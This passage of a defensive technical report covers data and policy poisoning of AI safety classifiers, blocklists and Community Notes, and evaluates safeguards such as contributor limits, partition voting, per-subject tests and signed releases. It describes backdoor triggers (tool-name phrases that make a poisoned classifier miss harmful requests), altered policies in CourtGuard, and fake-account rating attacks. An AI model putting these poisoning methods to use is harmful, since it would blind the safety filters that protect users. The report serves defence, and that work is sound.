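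Developers also download data for the later stages of training. In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models could hijack coding agents, which write and run software. An attacker's program could then run on the user's computer. A poisoned safety classifier can't do this by itself, because it only labels text. But if it guards a coding agent, a blind spot could let a harmful instruction reach the agent.

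Souly, Hu, Clarke, Bowers and their colleagues all poisoned models they had trained themselves. Their experiments show what planted data can do, but don't show that anyone has poisoned a public safety dataset. A real case might be hard to recognise. WildChat, for example, already contains thousands of jailbreaks that users copied from the internet, so a planted one wouldn't look suspicious.

### Shared policies

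Some newer classifiers work from written policies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, is a language model that reads a policy document when it runs and judges text against it. A developer can change what the model blocks by editing the document, without retraining the model. ROOST, a non-profit that supports open-source safety tools, set up a community around such models. A community like this can share policies as well as software.

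Suleymanov and colleagues give the example of a health company that wants to allow general wellness advice but refuse diagnoses and prescriptions. The company would need new training examples to adapt a classifier trained to refuse all critical medical questions, but it could adapt a classifier that reads a policy by adding a sentence to the policy.

This flexibility doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. Across the eight test sets in the comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 82% accuracy, compared with 77% for Llama Guard 4 and 86% for WildGuard, the best of the classifiers trained on labelled examples. Errors in the test sets' labels could affect all three figures.

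An attacker can alter a shared policy, like an ad-blocking list, by changing a single line, which takes effect as soon as a classifier loads the new version. Poisoning a training set would instead require planting dozens or hundreds of examples. If someone changed the health company's rule from refusing diagnoses and prescriptions to refusing "medical information", the classifier might refuse to explain what a blood test measures. But a maintainer who compared the two versions would see the changed words and could ask the reason for the change.

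Comparing versions doesn't catch every mistake. EasyList's rules are readable too, yet its wrongful blocks often went unreported for weeks. A policy can also be harder to check than a filter rule because a language model has to interpret it. An exception for "educational" requests may look reasonable and still let through a harmful request that claims to be for a class. Users would see nothing break, as with a bad exception rule in an ad-blocking list.

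Suleymanov and colleagues' own system, CourtGuard, gives an idea of how much damage one altered passage might do. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the policy documents into passages and finds the ones most relevant to the AI response it is checking.
2. One language model uses these passages to argue that the response is harmful, and another argues that it is acceptable.
3. A third model, the judge, gives the response 1 to 3 points for breaking the rules and 1 to 3 points for practical danger.
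4. A total of 5 or 6 means the response is unsafe, 4 means it is borderline, and 2 or 3 means it is safe.

Suppose a poisoned passage lowers the score for breaking the rules from 3 to 1 but doesn't affect the score for danger. The total for a response that scores 3 for danger drops from 6 to 4, and the response becomes borderline. The total for one that scores 2 for danger drops from 5 to 3, and the response is classified as safe.

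CourtGuard would retrieve a poisoned passage mainly when judging responses on related subjects, so a general test might miss it. But its two opposing models have to base their arguments on the retrieved passages, so someone investigating a wrong verdict can read the arguments and may find the passage responsible. Tracing an error to its source is much harder with a classifier trained on thousands of examples.

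The researchers also gave CourtGuard a policy for detecting Wikipedia vandalism, a task it wasn't built for, and it classified 90 of 100 sampled edits correctly. A system that adapts this easily to a new policy would probably follow a poisoned one too.

Checking the policy doesn't remove the risk from training data, because the model that applies the policy may have been trained on poisoned data. A backdoor in gpt-oss-safeguard could in principle make it ignore the policy whenever a trigger appeared, and reading the policy wouldn't reveal this. CourtGuard can run on different language models, so a developer could apply the same policy with two of them and compare the verdicts. This comparison could expose a backdoor that only one model has, if the test included the trigger. It wouldn't expose a poisoned policy, because both models would follow the same bad rule.

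## Review safeguards: what each one stops and what it costs

A project can stop a poisoned entry when the report arrives, when a maintainer reviews it, when a classifier learns from it or when a new version is released. If the entry gets past all of these, an appeal can still remove it. Researchers have tested some safeguards against simulated attacks. Others are supported only by the claims of the company that uses them, or are recommendations based on the earlier cases.

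| Stage | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Limits on each contributor | Advice based on experience at Google |
| Intake | Agreement among independent reporters | One company's account of its own system |
| Intake | Agreement across viewpoints, weighting by past accuracy | Simulated attacks |
| Review | Allowlists | Tests on real blocklists, for errors of any cause |
| Review | Second maintainer, limited rule languages | Recommendation |
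| Training | Splitting the data and voting | Mathematical proof, plus tests on images and language models |
| Release | Reference test sets, trial runs | Advice and company practice |
| Release | Signed lists that are the same for everyone | A design with speed tests |
| Release | Pinned versions, staged rollout, rollback | Recommendation |
| Repair | Expiry dates, fast appeals | Common practice, with little measurement |

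### Limits on each contributor

The simplest intake rule caps how many reports or training examples one account can supply. Bursztein also suggests decaying weights, which give each further example from the same person less influence. Suppose the first example counts fully, the second a half, the third a third, and so on. Eighteen examples from one account then have a combined weight of about 3.5. An attacker with one account would have to send about 37 million examples to match the full weight of the 18 submissions that poisoned Huang and colleagues' classifier.

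A cap on submissions per account or IP address stops one person from dominating the data, but organised spammers only have to buy more accounts. An attacker with 18 accounts would need only one submission from each. Such limits are common, and Bursztein considers them a major cause of the busy black markets where criminals trade accounts and IP addresses.

The cap also limits the most productive honest contributors, such as a volunteer who finds 200 phishing pages in a day. A project can exempt people with a good record, but an attacker can then build up a good record to get the exemption.

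### Agreement among independent sources

CrowdSec, a company that pools attack reports from its users' servers, lists an address only after at least 50 installations of its software, on many different networks, have reported it. Each of those installations needs at least six months of accurate reports. By its own account, the company receives over 60 million reports a day from more than 300,000 installations. It compares users' reports with those from its own decoy servers. It also keeps all, half, a quarter or none of the reports of a given type, depending on how easily that type of evidence is misread.

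These rules would stop an attacker who rents 50 machines today and reports a rival tomorrow, but a more patient one could get past them. Servers on the internet attract real attacks, so their machines could earn a good record by reporting those honestly. If a small server costs $5 a month, 50 of them cost $1,500 for six months. CrowdSec acknowledges that a long record doesn't prove good intentions, but counts it because having to build one makes an attack more expensive.

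Agreement between sources is also weak evidence if they copy one another. Suppose two lists each accept 1% of false reports. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false report in 1 of 10,000 cases. If the second list copies the first list's decision half the time, both accept it in about 1 of 200. Even independent sources can all record the same staged event. For example, one series of emails got Li and colleagues' servers onto most of the vulnerable blocklists.

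The main drawback is that the list misses threats only a few people have seen. CrowdSec says that most of the attackers it detects hit one or two machines and vanish, so it leaves them off the shared list. That makes sense for CrowdSec, but a similar rule kept most members' discoveries off the COVID-19 coalition's list. CrowdSec also advertises "zero false positives", but no published test supports this claim.

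### Agreement across viewpoints

Fifty real people can also agree because they belong to the same political camp. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, tries to discount that kind of agreement. Its contributors write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the calculation. The system models each rating (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful, 0 for not helpful) as

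rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

Here μ is the overall average and i_u is the rater's generosity. The system learns each rater's position, f_u, from past ratings, on a scale that usually corresponds to political leaning. The note also has a position, f_n, so the last term is large when the rater and note lean the same way. The note's quality score, i_n, must exceed 0.40.

The system looks for the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large ones. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives settings in which the penalty on the note's score, i_n, is five times the penalty on its leaning, f_n. The system therefore tends to attribute one-sided support to the note's leaning. Suppose μ and i_u are both 0.17, and every rater has position 0.5 and votes "helpful". With the raters' values held fixed, the note scores 0.28 and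 stays hidden, whether ten or ten thousand people vote. If half of the raters are at −0.5 instead, the note scores 0.57 and appears.

Raters can manipulate their position because they choose the ratings that determine it. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, simulated an attack using the system's public data. They trained a small model to predict a note's position and quality from its text. They used its predictions to guide 100 fake accounts, each of which rated 100 existing notes. The accounts ended up with positions from −0.4 to 0.4, so an attacker could use accounts from both sides to support a chosen note.

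Fewer than ten such ratings would have been enough to publish 7% of the notes with below-median scores. The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes that accounts can reach any position from −1 to 1, but the simulated accounts didn't cover that whole range. The attack failed on notes that raters had clearly rejected. The researchers estimated the cost at $30.50 per note, nearly all of it for ten accounts with verified phone numbers at $3 a month each.

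This test covered only the central formula. X has other checks, such as one for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, and real users might vote a bad note down once it appeared. X has also added a defence that came out of the research. It asks selected contributors for ratings, recalculates the score from those ratings alone, and keeps the note hidden if the two scores differ too much. If each account has a 1% chance of selection, the attacker needs 100 times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000 per note. That estimate comes from the paper's cost model, not from an attack on the new system.

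Maintainers of a phishing list could use this idea by asking randomly chosen volunteers to check a page instead of counting the people who came forward. They would need a large pool of active volunteers, which a project with four maintainers may not have.

The agreement rule itself suits fewer lists. It might stop one party's supporters from getting another party's emails marked as spam. But phishing reports don't divide people into two camps that way, and the rule would be too slow for them. Truong and colleagues cite research in which only 8.3% of proposed notes were ever published, after an average of 26 hours. In most of their simulations without an attack, the system left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished.

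### Weighting by past accuracy

Community Notes also ignores raters whose past ratings matched its decisions less than two-thirds of the time. Truong and colleagues tested this filter on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. It worked when there were few bad raters but failed once about 12% of raters consistently voted down helpful notes, because their votes had shifted the decisions the filter used to judge them. When bad raters targeted only notes that leaned one way, about 20% of raters could suppress every helpful note on that side without affecting the other. The share of that side's notes that got published fell from about 20% to 1%, which an operator could watch for.

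An alternative to the cutoff is to weight raters on a gradual scale. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes a method that gives more influence to raters whose ratings closely follow note quality, after allowing for political leaning. In a test on 45 million real ratings from 2024, the rater at the bottom 1% mark had 0.48 times the normal influence, and the rater at the top 1% mark had 1.45 times.

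They then simulated attacks in which groups of raters with real histories voted down good notes from the other side. Compared with equal weights, the squared change in the targeted notes' scores was 8% smaller with groups of 10 and 39% smaller with groups of 40. Even with groups of 40, the scores themselves moved only about 22% less, so the attack kept most of its effect. But the weighting also saved time, because the system needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy.

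Goyal and colleagues admit that an attacker could build a reputation by rating honestly, then use it against a few targets. They suggest giving recent behaviour more weight but didn't test this. The change would reduce the attacker's influence only after the abuse began, so it wouldn't protect the first targets.

In this version, new raters begin with normal influence. Requiring them to earn it would be safer, but consensus would take longer to form. On a phishing list, this requirement would also delay warnings from first-time reporters.

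### Review by maintainers

Requiring a second maintainer to approve each change would stop an attacker who has stolen only one account, and would give maintainers another chance to notice an honest mistake. This is a recommendation, and the number of bad entries it would stop is unknown. Both maintainers could miss that a rule is too broad if they read it without opening the pages it affects. A patient attacker might also become the second maintainer.

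EasyList's editors published about 17 versions a day during the years that Alrizah and colleagues studied. A five-minute second review of each version would have taken 85 minutes a day. If only one change in ten were risky enough to need a second review, it would have taken less than ten minutes. Risky changes would include rules that apply to every website, exceptions, blocks on long-established sites and the appointment of new maintainers. In an emergency, one person could act alone, but the change would lapse after a day unless a colleague confirmed it.

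An allowlist can catch some mistakes automatically. To build theirs, Bayer and colleagues started with 338 well-known domains that phishers often imitate. They added domains that the same companies had registered defensively or won in legal disputes, bringing the total to 17,215. They compared the allowlist with a year of phishing lists and found 73 wrongly listed domains at APWG (an industry group), 15 at OpenPhish and 5 at PhishTank. A check of Google Safe Browsing found another 21. APWG's errors included over a million addresses at one bank in Mauritius, whose login page creates a new address on every visit.

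Only 3.6% of these entries appeared in Tranco's ranking of the million most popular sites, so a popularity list would have protected few of them. Popularity lists can also exempt malicious sites. In May 2023, 465 of Tranco's top 500,000 domains had no owner, so a criminal could have registered one and inherited its exemption. Sites that host other people's pages, such as github.io, need an entry that exempts only the main site.

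An allowlist doesn't help small businesses that aren't on it, and it exempts a listed site even after criminals break into it. It also needs better protection than the blocklist, because a poisoned exemption overrides every later report about that site.

A limited rule language reduces the harm that any one entry can do. Ad blockers took this approach when they reserved powerful scriptlets for trusted lists. The drawback is that outside authors can't fix some problems themselves. Ordinary rules can also still block the wrong page. A written policy for an AI classifier is hard to limit in this way because almost any sentence in it could change a verdict.

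### Splitting the training data

Finding poisoned training examples is difficult. Reject On Negative Impact missed focused attacks on SpamBayes, and the screening of jailbreak reports missed about a tenth of the poisoned ones. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) trained a model to sort samples into clean ones and four kinds of poison. The model sorted 40% correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the damage without looking for the bad examples:

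1. Divide the training data into separate parts, such as 100.
2. Train one classifier on each part.
3. Show every new item to all the classifiers and take the most popular answer.

A bad example enters only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the answer is certain to survive the corruption of

⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

parts, where the brackets mean rounding down. If ties go to the runner-up, n₂ counts as one higher. With 100 parts and a vote of 80 to 20, an attacker who switches 30 votes gets a tie. The attacker therefore needs 30 or 31 parts, depending on the tie rule. The proof assumes that a single bad example gives complete control of a part, which is usually harder in practice.

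Levine and Feizi assign examples to parts with a hash, a number that a program calculates from the example. An attacker who knows the calculation could adjust 30 examples until each lands in a different part. A project that depends on outsiders should therefore group examples by contributor. Levine and Feizi didn't test this, but their reasoning still applies. If all of a person's examples go into one part, that person can change only one vote in 100, however many examples they send.

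The same applies to variants. Huang and colleagues' 18 submissions led to about 60 poisoned variants. If a program scattered these at random over 100 parts, they would reach about 45, more than enough to overturn an 80 to 20 vote. Keeping each submission's variants together would limit them to 18 parts, and keeping all of the contributor's submissions together would limit them to one. An attacker with 31 accounts could still reach enough parts, so the method depends on how hard it is to open accounts.

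Each classifier is less accurate because it trains on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this drop in accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The last column of the table gives the largest number of training examples that could be added or removed with at least half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Examples survived |
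|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

Dividing the photographs further made both results worse, because each classifier had too little to learn from. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, no defence can do much better than this one unless it uses a method that learns from less data.

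The loss in accuracy is much smaller when attackers can change only the labels, because each classifier can study all of the images and use the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on the photographs was 89%, and at least half of them were still classified correctly despite 392 false labels. This version would suit a project that takes its texts from a trusted collection and asks volunteers only to label them.

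Rare attacks are a problem for any version that groups examples by contributor. In WildChat, 45 users supplied all 274 uses of one jailbreak. Grouped by user, those examples would reach at most 45 of 100 parts, so most of the classifiers might never learn to recognise the jailbreak. In Rapid Response, all the variants of a jailbreak reported by only one person would go into a single part, and the other 99 classifiers could outvote the one trained on them. The project could copy the new examples into every part, but a person would have to check them first, which would lose some of the speed that Rapid Response was meant to provide.

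Running many classifiers also takes a lot of computation. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to language models that write text. The extended method reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%, but the models took much longer to respond. Retraining only part of each model saved time but weakened the guarantee.

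### Tests before release

A reference test set, like the trusted examples Bursztein recommends, can catch a poisoned classifier before anyone uses it. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the summary of an October 2026 talk about a classifier for harmful prompts, describes one such check. A retrained version goes out only if it still catches enough attacks and its false positives stay within a set limit.

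An overall limit on wrongly blocked questions can miss an attack on a single subject. Suppose a test has 100 harmless questions in each of 50 subjects, and a poisoned classifier blocks 98% of the law questions and nothing else. It blocks 98 of the 5,000 questions, just under 2%, so it would pass an overall limit of 3%. A separate limit for each subject would expose the attack. Twenty questions per subject would be enough to detect attacks this strong. Even the weakest of Huang and colleagues' five subject attacks, which blocked 47% of biology questions, would have only about a three-in-a-million chance of blocking none of the 20. Detecting a rise from 2% to 5% would take hundreds of questions per subject.

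Tests should also cover formats, languages and groups of users, such as small businesses or people who write in a dialect. For attacks on a product name, the most useful test is a pair of questions that differ only in the name, because a poisoned classifier's decision can depend on the name alone. When Huang and colleagues added "ChatGPT" to invented questions, the poisoned classifier also blocked 48% of questions about Claude. That share fell to 19% when they added "ChatGPT" to real WildChat questions. WildChat also supplied the harmless training examples, so the classifier learned to react to the name, the only consistent difference between the two groups.

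Blind spots are harder to test for, because an ordinary set of harmful requests won't reveal them unless it contains the right trigger. In one attack by Huang and colleagues, the poisoned examples were harmless requests from which they had removed any mention of generative AI tools. The classifier learned to treat such mentions as a sign of safety. It then missed 96% of harmful requests that began with a phrase about the image generator Midjourney, and 98% when the phrase named a different tool, Meshy.

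A project should keep part of its test set secret so that attackers can't design around it, and shouldn't fill the set from the public reports that supply the training data. Keeping the set current takes time because old attacks disappear and normal content changes. Volunteers who maintain a filter list can instead run each new version on saved web pages to check that it doesn't remove anything it should leave alone.

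A trial run can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In what Bursztein calls a dark launch, the new classifier judges the same traffic as the old one, but only the old one's decisions take effect. An attack on one product name barely changes the overall refusal rate, but it will stand out among the requests where the two versions disagree.

CrowdSec can similarly run new rules in "shadow mode", and after a suspected poisoning attempt it can replay past reports under different rules. A trial run takes extra computing, and somebody has to read users' messages to judge the disagreements. It can miss an attack on something that doesn't come up during the trial, such as next month's bid. Most sites on a phishing list would be gone before even a one-hour trial ended.

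### Signing, rollout and rollback

Reviewing a list does little good if users receive a different one. A digital signature lets software check that a file came from the holder of a secret key. If the maintainers keep that key off the update server, neither an intruder on the server nor the new owner of an expired domain can create a version that users' software will accept. But a signature doesn't show that an entry is correct, and anyone who steals the key can sign whatever they want.

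A signature alone also doesn't stop an operator from signing a special version for one company, as in Sebastian's scenario for ad blockers. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to expose this. The system condenses the whole list into one short code that everybody can compare. When a device blocks something, it receives a signature showing who added the entry and proof that the entry belongs to the list with that code. The user can take this evidence to a journalist or a court.

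The researchers, all at Google, measured the design's speed and found it practical, but took no position on whether anyone should adopt it. They also noted a conflict between openness and secrecy, because criminals can use a blocklist to find out which of their sites are still undetected.

Version pinning, staged rollout and rollback are recommended safeguards. With pinning, users keep a version they have checked until they choose another. This works well for training data because it prevents changes between review and download. It would be a poor choice for phishing lists, which are useful only if current.

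In a staged rollout, a small share of users gets the new version first. A one percent rollout of EasyList in 2019 would have reached 1.7 million devices, enough to reveal a broken search engine within an hour. It probably wouldn't have revealed a broken order form at a small shop, since more than half of EasyList's wrongful blocks went unreported for over a month. The other 99% of users would have waited longer for real protection.

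Rollback restores the previous version, so the project has to keep old versions and a way to deliver them that a bad update can't switch off. The bad update at eScan did switch off delivery. With a classifier, the project must also remove the poisoned examples from the training data, or the next retraining will bring the problem back. It can do that only if it has recorded which contributor and submission each example came from.

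### Expiry dates and appeals

Some entries are correct at first and become wrong later. Of the 21 domains that Bayer and colleagues found on Google's list, 19 had been the subject of ownership disputes and now belonged to the companies that phishers had imitated. An expiry date would have removed these entries without anyone having to complain. CrowdSec removes an address automatically when reports about it stop. But a real attacker can wait for the entry to expire and then start again.

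Exceptions need expiry dates even more than block entries do, because nobody complains about a site that is wrongly allowed. An exception could expire when the domain's registration does, so that a new owner doesn't inherit it.

Appeals limit the harm from what the earlier checks miss. They work only if the owner knows about the listing, can see the reason for it and can reach somebody able to change it. A maintainer other than the one who added the entry should decide the appeal, and the project should send any removal to everyone who received the entry. Bursztein warns against assuming that the person who seems to benefit from abuse is responsible for it, and this warning applies to victims of staged evidence.

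Reviewing complaints can take a lot of time. The vendor that Liu and colleagues studied received an average of 56 a day, which would take more than nine hours at ten minutes each. Criminals will also appeal, so a project should recheck the site before any quick removal and again a few days later. Half of the complaints in the study arrived more than 120 days after the listing, so a project should also check old entries without waiting for an appeal.

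### A procedure for a small volunteer project

The following procedure is this report's own proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes three maintainers, a public blocklist and about 20 changes a day.

1. **Intake.** Ask for evidence with every report, such as a saved page or the full email. Limit new accounts to ten reports a day. Count reports that rely on the same evidence as one.
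2. **First review.** One maintainer opens the page or reads the email before adding an entry, and records the reason.
3. **Second review.** Another maintainer must approve exceptions, rules that affect many sites, blocks on sites more than a year old, and changes to the allowlist or the team. An urgent change can go out first but lapses after 24 hours without approval.
4. **Test.** Check each version against the allowlist and about 200 saved pages, including small businesses and several languages. Don't publish a version that blocks any of them.
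5. **Release.** Sign and number each version, with the key stored off the server. Send routine changes to a small test group for a day. Keep the last 30 versions.
6. **Expiry.** Remove phishing entries after 30 days unless somebody confirms them again. Review other rules once a year.
7. **Appeals.** Answer within a day, and have somebody other than the original reviewer decide. Publish removals in a form that other lists can import automatically.
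8. **Monthly check.** Read 50 entries chosen at random. If 2% of the list is wrong, there is a 64% chance that the sample includes at least one of the errors.

This takes about an hour a day, at two minutes for each first review, five minutes for each of two second reviews and ten minutes for one appeal. A sole maintainer can replace the second review by waiting a day and looking again, although this wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the maintainer's account.

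If the project also trains a classifier, it should store the contributor's identity with every example and keep a separate test for each subject. Splitting only a few thousand examples into 100 parts would probably reduce accuracy too much. It would be more practical to limit how much each contributor can add and to check about 150 new examples by hand before each retraining.
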